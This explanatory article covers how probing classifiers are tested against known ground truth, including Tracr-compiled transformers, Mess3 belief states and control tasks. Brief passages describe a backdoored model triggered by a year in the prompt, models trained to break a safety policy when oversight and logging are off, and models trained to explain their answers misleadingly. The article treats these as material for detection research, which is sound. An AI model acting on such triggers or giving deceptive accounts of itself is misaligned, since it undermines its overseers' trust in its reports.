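# How case studies test whether a probe reads real structure inside a neural network

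## What a probe is and how a high score can mislead

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. For example, a probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb from the numbers inside a language model that nobody trained on grammar. If the probe predicts well, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four influential probing studies that claimed language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held, but the input text alone largely explained others.

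### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position in the input, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a mid-sized language model, an activation often has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

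To train a probe, researchers first freeze the network, meaning that its weights no longer change. They run labelled inputs through it, save the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels from what they saved. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing the thing they measure. The simplest version is the linear probe:

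p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the activation, A is a matrix with one row of weights per label, and b holds one constant per label. The expression Ah + b gives each label a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two labels, the prediction depends on A only through the difference between its two rows, which is a single direction in activation space. The probe predicts "noun" or "verb" according to how far the activation lies along that direction.

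A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own:

p = softmax(A₂ ReLU(A₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For two labels and 4,096 dimensions, the linear probe has 8,194 adjustable numbers, while a nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units has about 2.1 million.

Suppose two entries of the activation, u and v, are each +1 or −1, and a probe must predict whether they are equal. A linear probe, which thresholds a weighted sum of u and v, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A nonlinear probe can classify all four with only two hidden units, ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(−u − v), whose sum is 2 when the entries agree and 0 when they differ. It would score 100% even if the network never compared u with v. A claim that a property is "decodable" therefore needs to specify which kind of probe can decode it.

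The linear probe is interesting because it can do so little. No layer can add information about the input that earlier layers lacked, but a layer can make information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw file data. The printout contains more information, but nobody could read it quickly enough to act on it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that the validation error of linear probes fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last block of layers they probed.

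### Why training accuracy is not enough

Fitting a probe means choosing weights that give a small cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(correct label) over the training examples. Researchers then score the probe on examples held out from the fitting. The usual score for labels is accuracy. For numerical properties it is often R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical split, with about 64% of the examples for training, 16% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.

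Held-out data are indispensable because activations have so many dimensions that a linear probe can fit even random training labels. Suppose a probe is trained on 3,000 examples with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, and each example is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. To reproduce the labels, the probe's 4,096 weights have to satisfy 3,000 linear equations, one per example. The equations are independent, so a solution exists for any labels, and a training accuracy of 100% therefore shows nothing about the network.

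Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how far this freedom extends. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of two-way labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of (N − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1]

In plain words, the share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. With 3,000 points and 4,096 dimensions that is certain, since 2,999 tosses cannot give 4,096 heads. The share is still about 98% at 8,000 points, exactly half at 8,192 and about 1% at 8,400. Cover accordingly put the capacity of a linear unit at two patterns per adjustable weight. (The constant b acts as one extra dimension and barely changes these figures.)

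*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. If a plane that produces a given labelling of the old points can pass through the new one, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the labelling extends to the new point in only one way. A plane forced through the new point has one fewer dimension to move in, which gives the rule C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1). Applying the rule repeatedly yields the sum.

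A perfect fit to 3,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions implies nothing about the class of a new point, a question Cover also considered. A probe can assign a 3,001st activation in general position to either class and still fit the others perfectly. If the labels came from coin tosses, held-out accuracy will be about 50%. A held-out score well above chance requires some pattern that connects activations and labels.

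Real activations are not random points, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position. Still, Gao and colleagues report that the labelled activations in language-model probing are often nearly linearly separable. When the separation is complete, ordinary logistic fitting never converges, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large weights and tune it on the validation examples. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe in the same regime, with 2,625 training examples, 5,376 dimensions and arbitrary labels. In a later experiment in that study, the score on a control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 cases to 852, so a low score can also result from the probe's training conditions and reveal little about the network.

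### Five other explanations for a high held-out score

Suppose a noun-or-verb probe scores 95% on held-out words. The researchers hope this means the network learned a grammatical category and uses it, but at least five other explanations fit the score, and several can be true at once.

The probe, rather than the network, may have learned the task. Held-out examples are often new occurrences of old words, so a probe with enough capacity can memorize each word's usual category. Or it may compute the property from quantities that the network keeps separate, as in the toy case of u and v. Researchers check for memorization with control tasks, which use arbitrary labels that only the probe could have learned.

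The architecture alone may also make the property readable. A network with random weights still mixes and spreads out its input, which can produce activations that a linear probe can use. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes reached a median held-out accuracy of 0.653 on an untrained network, compared with 0.50 with shuffled labels and 0.998 on the first trained checkpoint.

Sometimes a property, such as a word's part of speech, can be predicted from the input alone. The word "the" is never a verb, and an ending such as "-ness" nearly always marks a noun. If a simple predictor scores 93% from spelling alone, a probe that scores 95% is weak evidence that the network computed anything. Garg proposes measuring what simple inputs predict, calling that the floor, and counting only the part of the probe's score above it.

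A probe may read a feature that only correlates with the one it is meant to detect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A direction that tracks how common a word is could be mistaken for one that tracks its part of speech. An ordinary held-out set won't reveal this mistake, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same correlation.

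Lastly, the information may be present but unused. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the model Qwen3 14B. Linear maps could often recover the relation between a term and its broader category, but edits along the directions those maps identified only weakly affected the model's word predictions.

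### Four claims inside "the network represents it"

Not all of these explanations cast doubt on the same conclusion. The sentence "the network represents part of speech" can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | What could make it false | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | The probe fits its training examples only | Score on held-out data, for a stated kind of probe |
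| The network learned it in training | The probe, the architecture or the input accounts for the score | Control tasks, random-weight networks, predictors that see only the input |
| The probe reads this property and not a neighbour | A correlated feature accounts for the score | Test data in which the two come apart |
| The network uses it | Later layers ignore the information | Edits to the activations while the network runs |

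The rows do not build on one another. An edit may show that the network uses a certain direction while leaving open whether the direction stands for part of speech or for word frequency. Not every purpose requires every row, either. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden backdoor, which behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. The detector was a single direction, the difference between mean activations on contrasting prompts such as a "yes" and a "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. Its AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input scores above a random normal one, exceeded 99%. That may be enough for an alarm, at least as long as the inputs resemble those in the test, but it would not support a claim about how the backdoor works.

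The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides evidence more coarsely into behavioural (what the model does), representational (what its activations encode) and mechanistic (whether the encoded information has a causal role). It treats mechanistic evidence as the strongest for claims about machine cognition, but finds little of it. For language models without agentic tools, the best representational and mechanistic evidence concerns world models in limited domains such as game boards.

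### Belinkov's baselines and controls

The most widely used account of what a probing experiment consists of is Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022). Belinkov explains that a probe's score depends on four things: the probe, the network under study, the dataset used to train the network, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. A score of 87.8, to use Belinkov's example, can't be judged high or low without comparisons.

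For a lower bound on the probe's score, researchers can use the score from always guessing the most common label, or train the same probe on simpler representations, such as fixed word vectors, or on a randomised version of the network. For an upper bound, which Belinkov calls a skyline, they can use human performance, the best published result, or a dedicated model that learns to predict the property directly from the input rather than from frozen activations.

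Controls, by contrast, isolate one confounder. Besides control tasks, Belinkov describes the control datasets of Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. A probe may therefore be able to decode a property that had no role in what the network learned to do.

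Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Many prefer linear probes, partly because they have less capacity to solve the task on their own, but Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of the information in an activation. Since activations retain most of the input, a powerful probe will often find nearly all of the input's information there. A simple probe measures how accessible that information is, which is usually closer to what people mean by a representation. Voita and Titov offer a compromise that scores accuracy and complexity together, using the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations.

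Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend, but that with proper controls researchers can make relative ones, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Researchers also have to choose the property in advance, so probes mostly help those who already have an idea of what to look for.

### Harding's criteria for a representation

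Belinkov's framework concerns the experiment. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, addresses the word "representation", which philosophers of cognitive science use to explain why a system succeeds or fails. Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
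- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The test of each one uses probes. A successful probe, meaning one whose average cross-entropy on held-out inputs falls below a chosen threshold, is enough to establish Information. The reasoning uses mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before seeing the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information, but a high loss doesn't rule it out, since a better probe might exist.

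For Use, Harding requires an edit to the activation that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, while probes for other properties still predict roughly what they did before. If the network's output then gets worse, the network was using the information. A probe is plausible if the later layers could extract the property the way the probe does, but Harding leaves open exactly which probes qualify.

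Harding's own example illustrates the third criterion. BERT, a language model fine-tuned here to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one can edit the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If the explanation is right, the model should then assign a higher probability to "grammatical".

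In practice, nobody can check that an edit leaves all other properties unchanged. Harding accepts this and has experimenters pick a finite set of properties to monitor, which makes representation a matter of degree. Where two properties are closely correlated, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. A more important problem for interpreting probe scores is that the Information criterion does not depend on where the information came from, so a successful probe on a network with random weights would satisfy it. Experimenters therefore need to use Belinkov's baselines alongside Harding's criteria.

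### The parts of a case study

A case study that tests a probe begins with a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. In the running example, the claim might be that a linear probe at layer 12 of a particular language model reads whether a word is a noun or a verb, and that the model learned this distinction in training and relies on it when classifying sentences as grammatical.

The next part is a test system, a network or data source with some structure that researchers know independently of the probe and can use as ground truth to check its reading. An artificial language would work here, because its written grammar defines the category of every word. The third part is a set of baselines, which includes the same probe on arbitrary labels, the same analysis on a random-weight network, and a predictor given only the words. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the measurements across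 random seeds and data splits, and looking at the trend across layers instead of the best layer alone.

The researchers then run a transfer test, using data where the suspected shortcut no longer works. If nouns in the training data are mostly rare and verbs mostly common, they test the probe on common nouns and rare verbs, where a probe that relied on word frequency will fail. Next, they intervene by deleting or changing what the probe found while the network runs, and compare the new output with the correct output according to the ground truth. They conclude with the strongest claim that the tests have not ruled out, and specify the kind of probe, the layer and the data for which it holds.

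## Test systems whose structure is known in advance

Researchers rarely know how a language model works, so they can't check a probe's reading against the model itself. But they can first try the same method on a test system whose structure they already know.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran an early test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, and a simulation gives access to all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording applied popular methods from neuroscience to it while it ran three video games. In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game. These belong to simple components such as adders,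 but someone who did not know the chip might conclude that it contains a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment measured a real causal effect, and Jonas and Kording could tell that the obvious interpretation was wrong only because they already knew how the chip works. An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip has only one physical type.

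Researchers obtain ground truth for neural networks in three ways. They can set the weights by hand to carry out a chosen mechanism, so they know every step of the computation. Only these networks come with a complete description of what their activations contain. Researchers can also train a network on data from a process they designed, so they know what there is to learn but not how the network learned it. Or they can fine-tune an existing language model until it follows a rule they chose.

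### From a program to activations

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions by giving each position a weighted average of values from other positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running activation called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

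RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that roughly match these layers. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that converts RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer without any training. Their main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

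- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all the earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the zeros and ones over the marked positions.

Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. The compiled model has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, such as each token's identity and position. The last two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first line of the program becomes an MLP layer that acts as a lookup table. The other two lines become one attention head, which gives almost exactly equal weight to the marked positions and almost none to the rest. The head therefore averages the zeros and ones of is_x over the marked positions, which gives the fraction the program needs.

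For the input "x a c x", the two variables take these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, after the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

(The model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end, which do nothing here.)

Lindner and colleagues name probes among the methods that compiled models could be used to test. Suppose someone trains linear probes on this small model to predict frac_prevs at the fourth position. Before the second attention layer, the activation there contains information about the fourth token only. If the tokens are independent random draws, that token accounts for a quarter of the variance in the fraction, so the best possible R² is 0.25. After the layer, the best possible R² rises to 1, which correctly shows where the network computes the variable.

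Probes for is_x would be misleading. They would score 100% on the input to the first layer, before the network has computed is_x, because one of the input dimensions already records whether the token is "x".

### Making compiled models plentiful and realistic

Each RASP program tests a method on only one mechanism, and the programs are hard to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 of them, along with the compiled transformers. Each program had to pass five checks, the last of which compared the transformer's outputs with the correct ones on 1,000 inputs. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 by hand. In a separate test on 101 of the programs, GPT-4-turbo wrote only 57 correctly, most of them easy.

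Language models have since become much better at this kind of work. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 wrote transformer weights directly, with no compiler and no training. It attempted each of 13 algorithmic tasks twice, and the resulting models always reached 100% accuracy on hidden test examples. For example, one model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeating a block of three ReLU units 1,000 times. Each repetition replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor. Eventually one number reaches zero and the other is the answer. A fresh session of Opus could rebuild a working version of every algorithmic model from a description of at most 200 words.

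Results were weaker for language. The best hand-written model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative uses 1,515 word patterns and a crude rule for negation. The models for detecting paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer. Researchers can now obtain as many known mechanisms as they like for algorithms, but they still lack them for most of what language models do.

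Compiled weights also look very different from trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks are thought to store many features in superposition, with more features than dimensions in an activation, so the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating a compiled model's activations to make the model harder to read. Rotation would defeat a method that inspects individual entries, but not a linear probe, which can use any direction equally well. The lack of overlap matters more for probes, because nothing in a compiled model interferes with the variable being probed.

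Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method capable of interpreting trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. If so, failure on a compiled model is strong evidence against a method, though success is only weak evidence that it works on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues also call such tests a minimum bar, but they add that some methods might rely on features that only trained models have, so even a failure would not be conclusive. For instance, a method designed to separate overlapping features has nothing to separate in a compiled model.

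Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They trained a projection that maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions and left all the other weights fixed. The model that computes fractions still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Training the projection alone had made the ground truth wrong for this model, because the compiled version used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed version stored the position as a single number.

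### Training a network to imitate a known mechanism

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains all of a transformer's weights but forces the network to follow a known mechanism. It assigns each working part of a compiled model to a part of the new transformer. Training uses interchange interventions, which replace part of the activation for one input with the same part of the activation for another.

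For example, suppose the compiled model of the program that computes fractions runs on "x a c x", but the output of the MLP layer that computes is_x is replaced with that layer's output on "a a a a". The compiled model then outputs 0 at every position. Training makes the same swap in the new transformer and penalises it if its output differs. An earlier version of this training never intervened on parts without an assigned role, so those parts could still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues swap those parts' outputs too, and penalise any change in the transformer's output.

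InterpBench contains 86 such models. One imitates a mechanism that other researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 decides which of two names completes a sentence, and the rest imitate Tracr programs. In the example Gupta and colleagues plotted, the model's trained weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinary trained network. They also ran ACDC, a tool that searches for the parts of a network responsible for a task. ACDC's results on ordinary networks correlated better with its results on InterpBench models than with its results on compiled models.

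In one check, Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of parts that had no assigned role. Setting these outputs to their average value had no effect, but setting them to zero did. This could mean that the known mechanism is slightly incomplete, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

These models also can't show whether a probe has found the right direction. Gupta and colleagues matched variables to whole attention heads and MLP layers, so we know which component computes a variable but not which direction in the activation encodes it. They mention training at the level of subspaces as future work. In a compiled model, the exact dimension is known, so researchers can check a probe's direction as well as its score.

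The imitation training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports trying it on 30 candidate programs from TracrBench. In 21 cases, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program did not compile in time, which left 8 usable models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) still builds on the collection, using 84 circuits and 163 labelled components to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does.

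### Ground truth in the data and in the model

Training a network on data with a known structure is much easier than building one by hand, but the network may not learn that structure. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this causes for testing feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a network's output. Several benchmarks derive the "correct" scores from how the data was generated. If a method disagrees with those scores, the method may be wrong, or the network may not have learned the intended function. Lee and colleagues therefore pair each of their tabular datasets with a handcrafted network that computes exactly that function.

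Even a network that solves its task almost perfectly may do so in an unexpected way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that all decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and compare the result with the correct sequence. The other two count, using the fact that a list of ten with a missing number must contain a duplicate. Sun and Toneva then used the technique of Gupta and colleagues to create 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate.

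One study compared activations using a measure that is near 1 when variants of two programs are as similar to each other as variants of the same program, and near 0 when they are clearly different. The measure averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A probe for "the third-smallest number in the list" should succeed on a network that sorts, but there is no particular reason to expect it to succeed on one that counts. Knowing the task, or the process that generated the data, is therefore not enough to tell whether the probe should succeed.

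### Mess3 and the belief triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) narrowed this gap in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by choosing data for which theory predicts what a good predictor must track, whatever algorithm it uses. They trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step.

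Mess3 has three hidden states, which can be called A, B and C after the tokens they usually emit. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The transformer receives only the letters as input.

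The best possible predictor maintains a belief, which consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. After each token x, it updates the probability b(s) of every state s:

new b(s) = P(x | s) × [0.9 × b(s) + 0.05 × (1 − b(s))] ÷ total

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the process is in state s after its latest move, before the predictor takes token x into account. P(x | s) is the probability that state s emits x, and dividing by the total over all three states makes the results sum to 1. Shai and colleagues write the same rule as η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where η is the belief as a row of numbers, T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix with the probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾.

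Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. The possible move between states leaves these probabilities unchanged, since all the states are equally likely. The predictor then multiplies them by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 respectively and divides each result by their total, which gives a belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

If the next token is B, the move first turns this belief into (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375). Multiplying by the probabilities of emitting B, which are 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, gives about (0.058, 0.097, 0.009). Dividing these by their total, 0.163, gives a new belief of about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). State B is now the most likely, but because of the earlier A, state A still has a probability of about 0.36. The sequence B, A would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05) instead, so a network that only counted letters could not recover the belief.

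Because the three probabilities sum to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal inside this triangle. Shai and colleagues could therefore test a specific prediction about the activations of a network that had received no information about the hidden states.

The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations to predict the next token. They then recorded its final-layer activations for all inputs and fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from them. The probe's output reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

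A probe with 64 inputs could not have fitted arbitrary targets here, because there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens alone. Shai and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the beliefs among the sequences, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the activations. The probe then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the remaining 80%, the error stayed about the same. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, which suggests that the architecture alone did not produce it.

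### Beliefs or next-token predictions?

These controls leave one alternative explanation, that a probe near the end of the network might only be reading the next-token prediction the network is about to output. In Mess3, the correct probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × b(A), and the same formula holds for B and C, so the belief and the prediction contain the same information.

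Shai and colleagues separated beliefs from next-token predictions with another process, called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a predictor has identified the latest token as the first random bit. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that bit was, so the next-token prediction is the same in both cases. The beliefs still differ, because the first bit helps determine the third.

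An ideal observer of the RRXOR process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state. A linear probe could recover these beliefs only from the activations of all layers joined together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network retained information that it did not need for its next output. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for Mess3 because a probe on all layers can combine activations that no part of the network uses together.

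In theory, an optimal predictor must distinguish between pasts that lead to different futures, but its beliefs need not be readable by a linear probe. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The finding that trained networks do represent them linearly is therefore empirical. If a linear probe had failed, that would not have shown that the information was missing.

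Shai and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the network performs the belief update. The formula above describes the ideal predictor, and a network could compute nearly the same numbers in another way. The probe also does not show that the network uses the beliefs the probe decodes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that editing the Mess3 network's activations along the directions of a standard regression probe had almost no effect on its predictions. The probe result supports the claim that training made the beliefs linearly decodable, for networks with 3 to 5 hidden states to track. In natural language, a full belief would have more dimensions than the activations, so a network could store it only in compressed form.

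### Planting a rule in a language model

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on a larger model by planting rules in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model with about two billion weights. The model takes the values of ten named fields as input and answers yes or no. In one scenario the answer is whether to violate a safety policy, and in the others it is whether to buy a car or choose a film. The rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields and ignores the rest. For example, one branch might give the answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

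Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept only the models that were more than 95% accurate. They ended up with 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, tree depth and type of explanation.

An investigator might learn the rule by asking the model, in which case a tool that reads activations would deserve no credit for finding it. The models therefore differed in their training in explanation. A third learned to explain their answers correctly, a third learned to give confident explanations based on irrelevant fields, and the rest received no such training.

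In the evaluation, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's answers, along with the output of one tool on the same inputs, and proposed a rule. A second language model applied the proposed rule to 90 new inputs. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
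| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only gradients and relevance patching consistently helped. Gradients measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each field, and relevance patching refines this method. The logit lens translates intermediate activations into word predictions, a sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a few active features, and circuit tracing follows connections between such features. None of these three reliably improved on the ten answers alone. Asking the model worked best if it had learned to explain itself correctly, but was counterproductive if it had learned to mislead.

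Even the best tool produced modest gains. A simple program that used only the ten answers and the assumption that the rule was a decision tree scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about as well as gradients. An AI research agent then tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. Using the car scenario, they measured what determined the importance score each tool gave a field. Whether the field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, after controlling for the field's identity and value. It explained only 2% for the logit lens, while the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly picked up the content of the prompt, whether or not the model used it.

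Pando did not include trained probes, but they would probably face the same difficulty. All ten values appear in the prompt, so a probe might well decode them all, including the six or more that the rule ignores.

Pando's ground truth is which fields and thresholds determine the answer. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as decision trees, so the benchmark can show that a tool picked the wrong field but not whether a probe found the right direction in the activations. The planted rules may also be stored differently from anything a model learns in ordinary training, because each model was trained on one narrow task with LoRA, a method that restricts how the weights can change. Zhong and colleagues consider failures more informative than successes, because a tool that cannot find a simple rule over ten labelled fields is unlikely to find a hidden objective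 in a deployed model, whereas a tool that succeeds on Pando might still fail there.

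## Checking whether the probe has learned the task itself

Researchers lack ground truth for most of the networks they want to probe, but they can still test the probe by training it on a second task that the network had no chance to learn. If the probe does well on that task too, its score on the real task is weaker evidence about the network.

### Random tags for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging. It relies on the difference between word types and word tokens. "The dog chased the ball" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. The real task assigns a tag to each token, and the right tag can depend on context. For example, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run".

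The control task uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags. For each word type, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. They then gave every token the tag of its type, whatever the sentence. The result might look like this:

| | the | dog | chased | the | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control tag | adverb | noun | preposition | adverb | verb |

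Knowing that "chased" is a verb does not help predict that its control tag is "preposition". A probe can succeed only by identifying which word an activation came from and memorising the tag for that word. It can only guess the tag of a word that never occurred in training. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word types occurred in the training data, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

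A word keeps the same control tag everywhere, so a probe that memorises words' tags in the training sentences can reuse them in the test sentences, just as it could with real tags. If every token had its own random tag, there would be nothing to learn, and any probe would score at chance on held-out sentences. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

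### Accuracy and selectivity on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that starts with a fixed vector for each word and adds information from the context in two further layers. They trained the probes on the first of these layers, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text. The accuracies and selectivities, in percentage points, were as follows:

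| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear probe score almost the same on the real tags. But the nonlinear probe also scored 92.8% on the random tags, so it could memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word it met. Much of its 97.3% on the real tags could also come from memorisation. Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. This concern is weaker for the linear probe, though 71.2% on the random tags is still a lot of memorisation for a weighted sum.

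The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the example above, "dog" depends on "chased". The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activation entries. It reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, so it was slightly more accurate on the arbitrary rules than on grammar.

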